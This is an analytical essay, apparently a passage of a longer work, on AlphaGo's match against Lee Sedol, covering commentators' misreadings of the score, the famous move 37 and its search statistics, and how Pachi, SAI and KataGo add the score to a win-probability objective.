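Moves 58 and 59 caused the most alarm. AlphaGo, playing White, had a group in trouble, but many live commentators had already found a problem for Black if AlphaGo fought on. Fan thought the game would be decided immediately if the group escaped. Instead, AlphaGo played an exchange that killed its own group. Fan then saw in the data that the win probability had hardly changed, and concluded that the program was not confused in the way it had been in game 4.

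That inference is weak. The estimate would also have stayed level if the search had undervalued the other move, because the estimate does not fall when the program passes up a move it rates too low. AlphaGo's win probability was 56 per cent at move 26 and only a little above 70 per cent at move 68, so a better move could still have raised it substantially. This was therefore probably not one of the slack moves AlphaGo made in endgames it had already won. Fan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game.

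The commentators were right that AlphaGo had gone wrong in this fight. Redmond traced the error back to move 48 and sensibly judged that it had cost about five points and was not fatal. Lee seems to have thought it more serious. In Fan's reading, Lee felt he had gone "from hell to paradise", and he played the cautious move 79 mainly because he thought he was ahead. The move made his group safer instead of running out into the centre. Fan believes that Lee would have run in nine games out of ten from that position. AlphaGo's analysis also favoured running, which would have left the outcome uncertain. If Fan is right about Lee's state of mind, misjudging the score affected Lee's play as well as the commentary.

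The widest gap between the human and machine verdicts came later. The British Go Association's match report describes Lee invading another corner, getting little for it, and "still struggling albeit a little ahead". The report gives no move number, but the order of events suggests that this was the invasion that began at move 107. AlphaGo had just estimated its chance of winning at 86 per cent. The report then describes a close, back-and-forth struggle, during which AlphaGo's estimate rose to 92 per cent. Redmond said after the game that it was hard to tell when AlphaGo had been ahead or behind.

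Lee resigned game 5 at move 280, about 2.5 points behind with only tiny moves left, so the commentators who called the game close were right about the score, even at the end. Fan's comment on move 144 was that the gap was small but AlphaGo's endgame could be trusted to keep it. Hassabis had more reason than most to believe the program's figures, but he still called the finish "incredibly close and tense", which is understandable two days after game 4.

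### Yudkowsky's hypothesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher and writer, offered an explanation on Facebook as AlphaGo was winning game 3, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He suspected that AlphaGo's games produce boards that look balanced to humans while the human's chances shrink, because it plays for the probability of winning and not for points. Professionals thought that the first two games had at first favoured Lee and then turned against him. On Yudkowsky's hypothesis, Lee's chances had instead declined steadily as he made slightly imperfect moves that left the board looking even. Yudkowsky wrote that strong humans were "giving away probability margins they don't understand while preserving their apparent territory".

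He thought AlphaGo probably had no model of human players and was playing as if against a copy of itself. He considered the misleading boards a coincidence of how Go works and did not suggest that AlphaGo was hiding its strength. He also drew broader lessons about powerful optimisers from the match, but the hypothesis about even-looking boards can be assessed without them.

After game 4, Yudkowsky added a note saying that AlphaGo's loss had at least partly invalidated the post. He thought it might take several years to find out what truly superhuman play against a top professional looks like, and whether it shares this feature. He also suggested that near-even games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo tree search, the search algorithm AlphaGo used, rather than a sign of play too efficient for humans to understand.

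Yudkowsky did not say how the quirk would work, but one possibility is that AlphaGo's slack moves can shrink a large lead until the score is nearly even, which makes the board look even. This might explain a narrow finish, but not much of the first half of game 5, when AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was between 56 and 76 per cent, low enough that its search should still have favoured stronger moves.

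The figures from game 5 partly fit the hypothesis. AlphaGo's estimate of Lee's chances fell from 44 per cent at move 26 to 8 per cent at move 144, and at least one report had him ahead during that period. But the decline was uneven. AlphaGo's win probability rose by eight percentage points between moves 80 and 90, as much as it did over the next 54 moves. Fan could also identify moves 79, 85 and 87 as the ones that hurt Lee's position. Professionals could recognise these as mistakes and explain them afterwards, with help from AlphaGo's analysis.

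### How a count of territory misleads

Commentators misjudged the games partly because a stone can be valuable before it surrounds any territory. At move 40 of game 5, AlphaGo, playing White, made a jump that enclosed no territory. According to Fan, it loosely connected White's groups on the left and right, limited what Black could build at the top and began to form "an invisible web" around the centre. Go players call this effect influence. A commentator counting only secure points would have given White no credit for the move. By move 80, the centre and left side were White's territory, and commentators could count the points that move 40 had helped to create.

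Stones can also keep some value after they die. When AlphaGo, playing White, lost its group at move 59, the dead stones still offered it possibilities, which Go players call aji. The obvious count, which gave Lee the captured area, left these out. Earlier in the game, Black could have refuted White's next move, 60. Now the same refutation would let White bring the dead stones back to life. Move 60 led to the large profit that took AlphaGo's estimate above 70 per cent. Fan thinks this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was playing for, though that would not make giving up the group the best choice.

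The right to move next is another asset that is not visible on the board. SmartGo's *four more games*, a post by a developer of Go software, describes how AlphaGo invaded at move 102 of game 1, got just enough out of the fight, and had the next move when it ended. AlphaGo used it to take the upper left corner with move 116, which the post calls huge. Someone who counted territory at move 115 and ignored whose turn it was would have missed the value of that corner.

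Professionals have methods for checking their first impression of a position. After 25 moves of game 5, Black appeared to have claimed considerable territory. The Chinese veteran Nie Weiping tested that impression by imagining the board without four white stones and four corresponding black ones. The overall balance stayed about the same, but Black's remaining stones were clearly crowded together and inefficient. He concluded that the opening favoured White, which agreed with AlphaGo's evaluation. But this kind of analysis takes time, and Nie did his after the game, while live commentators have to judge a position before the next move arrives.

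Small errors are even harder to notice. Lee made 140 moves in game 5. If the two sides started level after komi, his final deficit of 2.5 points is a net loss of less than 0.02 points per move. Real errors are less evenly spread, and both players made much larger ones that partly cancelled out. But several losses of half a point each are enough to decide a professional game, and a commentator whose count is uncertain by three or four points will not see any of them.

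A small deficit also becomes more serious as less of the board remains unsettled, even if the deficit doesn't grow. The table below applies the earlier bell-curve model to a player who stays exactly 2.5 points behind as the board fills up.

| Standard deviation of the final margin | Win probability when 2.5 points behind |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 42% |
| 6 points | 34% |
| 3 points | 20% |
| 1 point | 0.6% |

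A commentator would correctly describe this game as close at every stage, yet the losing player's chances would drop from 42 per cent to almost nothing even if that player made no further mistakes. Yudkowsky described much the same pattern, but it does not depend on the winner's objective. A human professional who gained a small early lead and kept it would produce the same sequence, as would a program that maximised its margin. Even-looking boards are therefore poor evidence, by themselves, that playing for win probability misleads people in some special way.

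### What stronger programs have added

AlphaGo's figures are not enough to determine how badly the experts misjudged these games, because AlphaGo also made mistakes. *AlphaGo*, an online catalogue of the program's matches and game records, lists a 100–0 result for AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee. To lose every game, that version must have misjudged many positions. AlphaGo's figures also generally favoured White, so some of the 56 per cent at move 26 of game 5 may be due to the 7.5-point komi rather than anything Lee had done.

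A proper test would use a much stronger program to estimate the win probability and expected score at each moment when a commentator judged who was ahead. If AlphaGo was well ahead in points while commentators saw an even board, they had miscounted, but if it was two points ahead and almost certain to win, they had counted well and underestimated how safe the lead was. No such comparison seems to have appeared for games 1, 2, 3 and 5. Yudkowsky's hypothesis therefore still lacks the evidence he expected within a few years, although programs strong enough to provide it have existed since 2017.

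The results of later versions are the next best evidence. Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo, playing online mostly under the name Master, won 60 fast games out of 60 against strong opponents, including many of the world's best professionals. Only 14 games were decided by counting, with margins from half a point to 7.5 points and a median of 2.5. A program can therefore be practically unbeatable and still win by scores that look narrow, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

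The 14 games are not a fair sample, though, because players who are far behind usually resign. Master's opponent resigned in 45 of the other games, once after only 104 moves, and the remaining game ended by timeout. Most of the players who lost to Master could see without counting the board that they were beaten.

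## Move 37 of the second game

AlphaGo's most famous move came early in game 2, on 10 March 2016, while the result was still open. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge, to claim territory there. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a black stone diagonally next to Lee's on the fifth line.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a move that presses on an opposing stone from the side facing the centre to keep the opponent's area along the edge low. The target is usually a stone on the third line, so the shoulder hit is usually played on the fourth. Playing it on the fifth line changes what each side gains.

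### Why players expected it to be bad

Players make territory most easily in the corners and along the sides, because the edge of the board does part of the enclosing. After a shoulder hit, the defender usually pushes along the side, and the two players build parallel rows of stones, the defender's facing the edge and the attacker's facing the centre. If the defender's row is on the third line, each stone in it is worth three points, because the scoring that Go programs use counts the stone's own point and the two between it and the edge. On the fourth line, each stone is worth four. A shoulder hit on the fifth line therefore offers the defender a third more territory along the side than one on the fourth line. In return, the attacker gets a wall facing the centre, where territory is harder to make because no edge helps to enclose it.

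*Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes move 37 as looking at first like a beginner's move, since White could make the whole right side solid by adding a stone directly below Lee's. Redmond suggested that a "more normal move" would have been three rows further down, where it would have supported Black's stones in the lower right and prepared a slide into White's area from below.

The teaching had exceptions, and Robert Jasiek pointed one out on the day of the game in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread begun by emeraldemon. Takemiya, a Japanese professional who liked to build huge areas in the centre, had reduced opponents' sides from as far in as the sixth line and let them have fourth-line territory in exchange. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move.

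### How Redmond, Fan and Lee reacted

Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off because he assumed somebody had relayed the wrong move. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, an automatic transcript of the 2017 documentary about the match, includes some of the live commentary. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. There were also remarks that it was exciting and original, and that it was too early to tell whether it was good. The commentators were more puzzled than dismissive, at least once they accepted that the move was real.

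Fan Hui had spent months playing against AlphaGo as DeepMind's adviser, but the move was still "a big shock" to him. In the film he says a human would never play it because "it's just bad", and then adds, "We don't know why." He was applying a rule he no longer needed to justify. But the longer he looked at the move, the more he liked it, because it seemed to join Black's earlier stones into a network.

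Accounts of Lee's reaction differ. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, he leaves his chair after the move, while in the film he has already gone out to smoke when Aja Huang places the stone. According to the blog post, Lee used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he replied. Fan says he thought for more than 12 minutes, when one or two would be normal. Both figures could be right if Lee's clock ran for a few minutes before he came back. Lee says in the film that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but that this move persuaded him it was creative. After losing, he told the press that AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game", according to the British Go Association.

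### One chance in ten thousand

The film is also a source for the best-known figure about move 37, AlphaGo's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human player would choose it. A member of DeepMind's team looked up the figure after the commentators had agreed that no human would have played the move.

That number comes from the policy that guides the search. In the design that Silver and colleagues published, this policy learned only to imitate human games. DeepMind had also trained a second policy through self-play, which beat the imitation policy in more than 80 per cent of their games. The imitation policy still worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. So *P(c)* in the PUCT rule was an estimate of how often people would play a move, not the probability that the move was good, that AlphaGo would choose it, or that AlphaGo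 would win after it.

The 1 in 10,000 figure also doesn't describe top professionals, since the film says the training games came from strong amateurs. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* quotes Fan as saying that no experienced human would ever have played the move, with that figure as support. The figure doesn't support so strong a claim. The policy's success in predicting common human moves is also poor evidence that its very small probabilities are accurate.

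A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less unusual than it sounds. About 325 points were empty at move 37, so a player choosing at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often as the policy predicted. But most positions contain many moves that hardly anyone would play. If 200 of the 325 each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would still play one of those 200 about once every fifty moves, and nearly all of them would be errors. Hassabis says on the Google Arts & Culture page that anyone can be original by playing at random, but that a creative move must also be effective.

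### How the search can reach such a move

The PUCT rule gives a move with such a low probability almost no bonus, so AlphaGo should have had trouble finding move 37. A small example shows how the search can still choose such a move.

Suppose a conventional move has a policy probability of 0.5 and an average result of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55 per cent chance of winning. The shoulder hit has a policy probability of 0.0001. The search has not tried it yet, so assume it starts with the same provisional value of 0.10. Suppose also that its average proves to be 0.20, or a 60 per cent chance of winning, once the search has explored the move. The table uses KataGo's constant of 1.1 and ignores all other moves.

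| Playouts so far | Conventional move's total | Shoulder hit's total | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.101 | Continues with the conventional move |
| 5,000 | 0.108 | 0.108 | Tries the shoulder hit for the first time |
| 5,001 | 0.108 | 0.204 | Continues with the shoulder hit |
| 10,001 | 0.111 | 0.200 | Has now given the shoulder hit more playouts |

During the first 5,000 playouts, the search tries only the conventional move, whose bonus shrinks while the shoulder hit's bonus slowly grows. The search then tries the shoulder hit once. Both bonuses are tiny by this stage, so the search switches to the shoulder hit because its average is higher. After another 5,001 playouts, the shoulder hit has the higher count, so the program plays it.

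In the example, an average of 0.12, just one percentage point more in winning chances, would have been enough to produce the same result after 10,001 playouts. This suggests that the move did not need a very high average to overcome such a low probability, as Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that it must have. Getting the first playout is harder, and the search could have missed the move altogether, a possibility Bailey also raises. If the provisional value of an untried move were 0.05 instead of 0.10, the search would not try the shoulder hit until after more than 200,000 playouts, and the program might run out of time first.

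The wedge that caught AlphaGo unprepared in game 4 also had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. But it was a reply to AlphaGo's own move 77, so only playouts that began with that move could reach it, whereas every playout could begin with the shoulder hit. That difference alone could explain why AlphaGo found the shoulder hit but missed the wedge.

### What KataGo makes of it

AlphaGo's win-or-lose objective does little to explain this move. The game was undecided, so move 37 was not a slack move. AlphaGo might still have been giving up points for safety, but if so, a program that also values points should tend to prefer a different move.

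AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, whose objective includes the score, would have inserted another exchange first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo still puts winning first, so a program that maximised only its margin would be a cleaner test of whether the move depends on the objective. But the move looks like ordinary good play whether or not the objective includes the score.

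Wu assessed the move more fully in a LessWrong discussion, *What was so great about Move 37*, started by someone who had never played Go but used "Move 37" as shorthand for brilliant machine ideas that no human would consider. Wu replied that the policy of a recent KataGo network gives the move about 25 per cent before any search. At that probability, the shoulder hit in the example above would get its first playout almost immediately, so it was not especially hard to find, though it was far from what people played. KataGo's policy is trained on the program's own games, so the change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4 mostly reflects whose games the network learned from.

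Wu also wrote that stronger programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Neither Wu nor AI Sensei gives a figure for the difference, but if the options were about equally good, any advantage in points or winning chances is unlikely to have been large.

Another participant in the discussion also stressed that the move did not shift the probability of victory. This is weak evidence against the move's brilliance, because a position's evaluation already assumes good play, so even a brilliant move should leave it roughly unchanged. If Black has a 55 per cent chance before the move, the best move keeps it at 55. A move is brilliant when the alternatives are much worse, say 45 per cent. Wu's comparison with the alternatives is therefore the relevant evidence, and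 by that measure move 37 was one of several good moves.

The experts' mistake was also one of judgement rather than the failure of calculation that people usually imagine. Wu, a strong amateur, sees no critical tactics around the move that a deep search could solve. The likely continuations and the shapes they lead to are fairly obvious. The difficulty is judging whether those shapes will be good for Black over the next 50 to 100 moves, and no program can settle that by calculation either. Redmond and Fan could probably read the sequences well enough but had learned to undervalue the resulting positions.

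The Go teacher Nate Morse describes a similar gap in a 2026 interview with the game designer Lantz. He argues that a top professional can read ahead as well as a modern program but cannot accurately tell which of two quite different outcomes is better by a point or two. This is also why the LessWrong author was unlikely to get good value for the $100. Wu doubts that any explanation of the move in words would do more than satisfy curiosity. Today's professionals may judge the move more accurately, but he thinks that would be mostly because they have practised with the programs.

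Fan may be right that the stones join into a network, but he already knew who had played the move when he said so. He would have had little reason to look for a network if an amateur had played it.

### Whether it won the game

On the day of the game, Hassabis said he was pleased that AlphaGo had played what the commentators considered "some quite surprising and beautiful moves" (American Go E-Journal). Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) went much further in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that move 37 "proved to be decisive" and that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. He calls this a display of incredible foresight.

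The stone did become useful. Lee, playing White, did not make the right side solid straight away, although the teaching predicted that White would. He felt he had to protect the area above, so he played on the fifth line, directly above AlphaGo's stone. In the closing phase, Black pushed White's border on the right back from the fourth line to the second over four rows. This left White with two points fewer in each row than a fourth-line border would have given, or eight fewer in all. The British Go Association's report says that AlphaGo outclassed Lee in part of the middle game in the centre, where a fifth-line stone should help.

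That is still far from deciding the game. If other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would probably have done about as well without this one. Many other moves also helped to push White's border back, and the eight points don't include whatever Lee gained by playing elsewhere. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* had already said in 2016 that the move "did not win the game".

During game 1, DeepMind's team also said that AlphaGo searched about 50 or 60 moves ahead, so it could not have calculated what the stone would be doing a hundred moves later. The value network could judge, as an experienced player does, that a stone in that area tends to help across many possible games, without planning how it would be used in this one.

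The move may have hurt Lee simply by using up his time. He spent about a sixth of his remaining time on one reply, and later ran into overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* calls the move a blow "in human terms" and compares its effect on Lee with that of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue on Garry Kasparov, who by the author's calculations played well below his usual strength in their match. A surprising move could have had this effect on Lee even if it had been mediocre.

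### What professionals took from AlphaGo

Within hours of move 37, a member of the forum thread suggested that people had undervalued the centre, and Fan later said that AlphaGo's style had freed human players from tradition. However, one of the clearest early borrowings from AlphaGo supports the opposite view of the centre. Google DeepMind (2017) describes an AlphaGo corner sequence in which White lets Black build a powerful wall and then plays as if the wall were worth less than it looks. The wall may even become a target if Black does not reinforce it. Most players would not have considered this line, but Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, used it in a tournament game and won.

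In one case AlphaGo accepted less territory in exchange for influence over the centre, and in the other it gave the opponent influence that most players would have feared. Neither case supports a new rule about the centre. The fifth-line shoulder hit worked because of how it fitted the rest of the board, and a professional who copied it in every similar position would have missed that. Wu thinks later surprises from Go programs affected professional play much more than move 37 did.

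### "Move 37" as a figure of speech

*Some questions after move 37* (2016), a blog post from two days after the game, asked whether people would one day talk about move 37 as they talked about "move 36", the 1997 Deep Blue move that led to suspicions of human help. The post also said that no observer could have calculated far enough ahead to understand the later significance of move 37, so the story that the stone had a distant purpose began before the match ended.

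"Move 37" has since become shorthand for a surprising and effective idea from any AI system, including those built on language models. According to the LessWrong post, people who use the phrase often mean that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can find things that imitation cannot. The game supports this claim fairly well. AlphaGo's policy trained to imitate human players would have played the shoulder hit once in 10,000 tries, and AlphaGo chose it only after a search that used a value network trained on self-play.

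In his anniversary essay, Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent, "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write many variations of the programs that have scored best so far. The LessWrong author doubts that this is much like move 37, because AlphaEvolve seems to succeed by trying for a very long time, and people can understand what it finds. A mathematician can also confirm a new multiplication method by working through the algebra, while the professionals watching game 2 had no way to prove that AlphaGo's shoulder hit was sound.

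## Programs that also value the score: dynamic komi, SAI and KataGo

Slack moves bothered programmers years before AlphaGo played in public. Around 2011, Go programs that judged positions by random playouts were playing exhibition games against professionals, who gave them several handicap stones. A program that starts with six extra stones wins almost every playout whatever it does, so its estimated win rates barely distinguish one move from another. The remedies that programmers tried over the next decade all bring the score back into the choice of moves, but they differ in how they do it and in how much win probability the program may give up for points.

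### Moving the target during the search

Dynamic komi changes the komi in a program's search but not in the actual game. When the program is far ahead, the search might subtract ten points from its score, so that only larger wins count. When the program is far behind, the search adds imaginary points to its score, so that some of its playouts count as wins.

Baudiš and Gailly (2012) explain in *PACHI* why dynamic komi helps. The search compares moves most accurately when the program wins about half its playouts, and less accurately when it wins or loses nearly all of them. Without dynamic komi, their open-source program Pachi would often steer towards a half-point win by playing what they call "silly moves". Althöfer, a researcher at the University of Jena, quotes Baudiš, who in 2011 blamed the problem on a "low signal-to-noise ratio".

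The bell-curve model from the discussion of AlphaGo's slack moves shows roughly how low the ratio can be. In a middle game with a standard deviation of 12 points, a program that leads by 30 gains only 0.13 percentage points of win probability from one more point. It needs about 3,600 random playouts to reduce the sampling error in its win rate to that size. If it must win by 25 extra points, it is in effect leading by 5. One more point then adds 3 percentage points, and about 250 playouts are enough.

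Baudiš tested several rules for choosing the extra komi. The simplest applies only to handicap games and depends on the number of handicap stones *H* and the move number *t*:

$$k_{\text{extra}} = 7H\left(1-\frac{t}{200}\right)$$

With six handicap stones, Pachi must win by 42 extra points at the start, 21 at move 100 and none from move 200 onwards. One extra handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so Pachi has to protect roughly half its initial advantage and can lose the rest gradually.

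A more flexible rule adjusts the extra komi according to the win rate. Pachi adds a point when it wins more than half its playouts and removes one when it wins fewer than 45 per cent. Late in the game, a single point can separate almost certain victory from almost certain defeat, so the rule could keep adding and removing the same point indefinitely. To prevent that, Pachi records the lowest extra komi at which its win rate fell below 45 per cent and from then on keeps the extra komi below that value.

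Both rules improved Pachi's results against the older program GNU Go when Pachi received between one and six stones. When Pachi gave the stones, only the flexible rule helped. Pachi still made worse use of handicap stones than GNU Go at its weakest setting, which does not directly maximise win probability. However, GNU Go's opponent was a stronger setting of the same program, which may have distorted the comparison.

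The even games are more surprising, because aiming for more than a bare win made Pachi win more often. Pachi with the flexible rule beat Pachi without it in 54 per cent of very fast games and in 58 or 59 per cent of games with more time. This supports Spight's complaint that slack play is dangerous when the estimates behind it contain errors. But the evidence comes from programs with noisy random playouts, and against GNU Go the improvement in even games, from 27 to 29 per cent, was within the margin of error.

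The obvious objection to dynamic komi is that the program estimates its chances under a different komi from the one in the real game. In the earlier example, a quiet move wins by 1.5 points in 95 cases out of 100, and an aggressive move wins by 30.5 points in 70. If the program requires ten extra points, the quiet move never succeeds, but the aggressive move still succeeds in 70 cases. The program therefore plays the aggressive move, which raises its chance of losing the real game from 5% to 30%.

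*One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a post to a computer-Go mailing list, proposed a way round this. The program first searches with the real komi. If the two best moves have clearly different win rates, it does nothing further. If they are nearly equal, it searches only those moves again, with some extra komi. In the example, 95 and 70 per cent are clearly different, so the program keeps the quiet move. The extra komi only decides between nearly equal moves, which is where slack moves arise. Pachi's developers chose a simpler method, and by 2012 the program used the handicap formula for a fixed number of moves and then raised the extra komi whenever its win rate exceeded 85 per cent.

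### SAI: a win probability for every komi

Dynamic komi suits random playouts because each one ends with a score that the program can compare with any komi. A value network like AlphaGo's gives only a win probability at the komi it was trained on. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues therefore changed what the network predicts. Their program, SAI, is a modified version of Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaGo Zero's published design.

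For each position, SAI's network gives two numbers, α and β, which together define a curve:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k+x)}}$$

Here ρ(*x*) is the win probability of the player to move if that player received *x* bonus points, and *k* is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. α is the player's expected lead on the board before komi, or more exactly the lead that a komi of the same size would cancel, giving each side a 50 per cent chance. β measures how settled the game is. It is around 10 at the end, when one point takes the win probability from almost 0 to almost 1. It is far smaller early on, when the win probability rises gradually over many points.

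This network is hard to train because a finished game supplies a single win or loss, which cannot determine two numbers. Morandin and colleagues solved this by branching. After each training game, their system went back over the positions and, with a probability of 2.5 per cent for each, started a new game from there with a komi that the network estimated to be fair. Many positions thus led to two results at different komi values, and the network also trained on large komi values in positions where they made sense.

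SAI can play for a margin by averaging the curve over a range of imaginary handicaps, which is controlled by a setting λ. At λ = 0, SAI uses only the real win probability and behaves like Leela Zero. At λ = 1, the range runs from no handicap to the one that would make the current position even.

In the earlier endgame choice, move A keeps a lead of 4.5 points and move B cuts it to 2.5. Suppose β is 4.

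| | Move A (leads by 4.5) | Move B (leads by 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at λ = 0 | more than 0.9999 | more than 0.9999 |
| Value at λ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

At λ = 1, the range covers handicaps from 0 to 4.5 points. Move A still wins at nearly all of them, while move B wins only at those below 2.5, which is 56 per cent of the range. The difference between the moves, previously too small for any search to detect, is now large. SAI sets the range from the current position and keeps it for the whole search. Otherwise, a line containing a blunder would bring in bonus points that partly hid the blunder.

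In a small test, Morandin and colleagues trained SAI on a 7-by-7 board and gave 13 networks five positions in which one winning move scored more than another. In three of the positions, a higher λ made the networks choose the larger win more often. In the other two, they already chose it more than 90 per cent of the time at λ = 0, even though White would have won one of them with any move, including a pass. An objective that ignores the margin evidently does not always produce slack moves. SAI's branched games may explain this case, because their altered komi makes otherwise wasted points decide the result, and the policy learns from those games too.

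The two numbers also describe a position more fully than a win probability can. In one test position, Black was 13 points ahead on the board, or 3.5 after the 9.5-point komi used in the tests, but the lead depended on a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. Leela Zero networks trained for the small board produced estimates of Black's win probability scattered almost evenly between 0 and 1. The SAI networks' estimates of the lead also varied, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but their low values of β indicated that the position was unsettled. In a simpler position, where White was 5 points behind before komi, the SAI networks estimated the deficit at 7.1 points on average, and many of them predicted a familiar-looking move that loses a point.

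Playing for the margin did not obviously make SAI weaker. Two training runs differed only in whether λ was 0 or 0.5, and their networks finished with strength scores of 2.35 and 2.38. The runs Morandin and colleagues report ranged from 1.94 to 2.39. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one run of each kind on a tiny board. The board was also too small to show whether SAI would beat weak opponents by larger margins, which it was built partly to do. The team later moved to a 9 by 9 board.

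### KataGo's objective

Wu, who had defended win-only programs on the forum, built a reward for points into KataGo. His stated reason was practical. The score would make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. In the appendix to his paper, Wu defines the objective as the sum of two parts, where *x* is again the final margin:

$$u_{\text{win}}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)$$

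$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=c_{\text{score}}\,f\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right),\qquad f(z)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

The first part is AlphaGo's objective, and the second is the score utility. The score utility's weight, *c*<sub>score</sub>, was 0.5 for the first two days of Wu's main training run and 0.4 for the remaining 17. *b* is the board's width, which is 19 at full size, and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin at which the score utility is zero. Before each search, KataGo sets *x*<sub>0</sub> to the network's predicted final margin in the current position.

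Since *f* always lies between −1 and 1, the score utility always lies between −*c*<sub>score</sub> and *c*<sub>score</sub>. With a weight of 0.5, every win has a total utility above 0.5 and every loss has one below −0.5, so no number of points can make a certain loss better than a certain win. The score can still outweigh a difference in win *probability*.

Suppose KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points, so *x*<sub>0</sub> = 10. The score utility is then 0.5 × *f*(0.5/19), or about 0.008, for a win by 10.5 points and 0.5 × *f*(−9.5/19), or about −0.148, for a win by 0.5, a difference of 0.156. The expected value of sign(*x*) is 2*p* − 1, so each percentage point of win probability adds 0.02. The ten extra points therefore add as much utility as 7.8 percentage points of win probability, and KataGo would choose a move that kept them even if it lowered the win probability by nearly that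 much.

That calculation treats each margin as certain, but KataGo averages the score utility over a bell curve, using the mean and variance that the network predicts for the final margin. If the standard deviation is 12 points and the two moves lead to average margins of 10.5 and 0.5, the difference in utility shrinks from 0.156 to about 0.128, which is equivalent to 6.4 percentage points of win probability.

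### Why the curve flattens

The table shows how the score utility grows above *x*<sub>0</sub>, still with a weight of 0.5 on a full board and without averaging.

| Points above *x*<sub>0</sub> | Score utility | Equivalent gain in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 5 | 0.082 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 0.258 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 0.359 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 0.440 | 22.0 |

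The first ten points are worth 7.7 percentage points and the next ten only 5.2. Going from 40 points to 100 adds about as much as the first five points. Wu wanted KataGo to collect simple, likely points without chasing large, unlikely gains or worrying too much about large, unlikely losses.

Suppose KataGo leads by 30 points and can attack a group. The attack gains 100 points one time in ten and loses 5 otherwise, and KataGo wins either way. On average, the attack gains 5.5 points. If every point added as much utility as the first one in the table, the attack would raise the utility by 0.09 and KataGo would play it. Under the arctangent curve, the attack lowers the utility by 0.03, so KataGo does not attack.

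*x*<sub>0</sub> has to move because the curve flattens far from it. If *x*<sub>0</sub> stayed at zero and KataGo led by 60 points, one more point would be worth less than a tenth of its usual value, and the slack moves would return. Resetting *x*<sub>0</sub> puts the steep part of the curve where the game currently stands. Dynamic komi moves the threshold between winning and losing to the same place, but KataGo keeps the real threshold and adds a smaller incentive to gain points.

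The incentive is large enough to change which move the search selects. In the earlier endgame example, a win-only program gave move A about 300 of its 1,000 playouts and move B about 600. With the score utility, A's average is higher by about 0.033. Under the PUCT rule, A then receives about 540 playouts and B about 400, so the program plays A and keeps the two points. Over many training games, the policy should therefore come to favour A before any search.

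Pachi had once used a similar but much weaker bonus. The bonus made up a small part of each playout's result and grew linearly with the score, up to 40 points. Ten extra points were worth about one percentage point of win probability, compared with nearly eight in KataGo. Baudiš and Gailly had replaced the bonus with dynamic komi by 2012.

### The current settings

The released program uses a revised form of the objective. As of 2024, the defaults in *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's example settings file, give winning a weight of 1 and split the score utility into two parts. One part has a weight of 0.30 and follows the predicted score. The other has a weight of 0.10 and is called static, which suggests that its centre stays at zero. The two weights add up to 0.40, the same as *c*<sub>score</sub> for most of Wu's training run.

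By default, KataGo also moves the centre of the larger part 20 per cent of the way towards zero, up to a limit. If it expects to win by 10 points, the centre is then at 8. When KataGo is ahead, its expected score is therefore slightly above the centre, where each extra point is worth less than the one before, so an equal chance of gaining or losing the same number of points lowers its utility. The same gamble raises its utility when it is behind, because its expected score is then below the centre. The shift should make KataGo play a little more safely when ahead and take slightly more risks when behind.

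Other settings are mostly for the comfort of human opponents. KataGo gets a bonus of up to half a point for ending the game in a way that people find normal, such as filling the neutral points and not playing pointlessly inside its own territory. By default, resignation still depends only on winning chances, and KataGo may resign once its estimate has been below 5 per cent for three turns in a row, even if it is losing by very little. Users who want to see such games finished can stop it from resigning when the predicted deficit is 10 points or less.

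### What the points cost

In principle, a program that values the score must lose some games it would otherwise have won. In an earlier example, AlphaGo chose a 98 per cent chance of winning by 1.5 points over a 96 per cent chance of winning by 12.5. Suppose both moves lose by half a point when they fail, and *x*<sub>0</sub> is 12. With the weight at 0.5, KataGo's total utility is about 0.92 for the move with the larger margin and 0.80 for the safer move. KataGo would therefore choose the larger margin and lose 4 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

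Whether this happens in real games depends on how accurate the probabilities are. A gap of two percentage points may be smaller than the network's error, and eleven points in reserve protect well against a misread group. If so, KataGo might win more often by keeping them, as Pachi seems to have done in games against itself. Valuing the score could lower KataGo's win rate, raise it or leave it unchanged, and only a match between two otherwise identical versions would settle which. Wu's paper doesn't include such a test, and no one else seems to have published a measurement.

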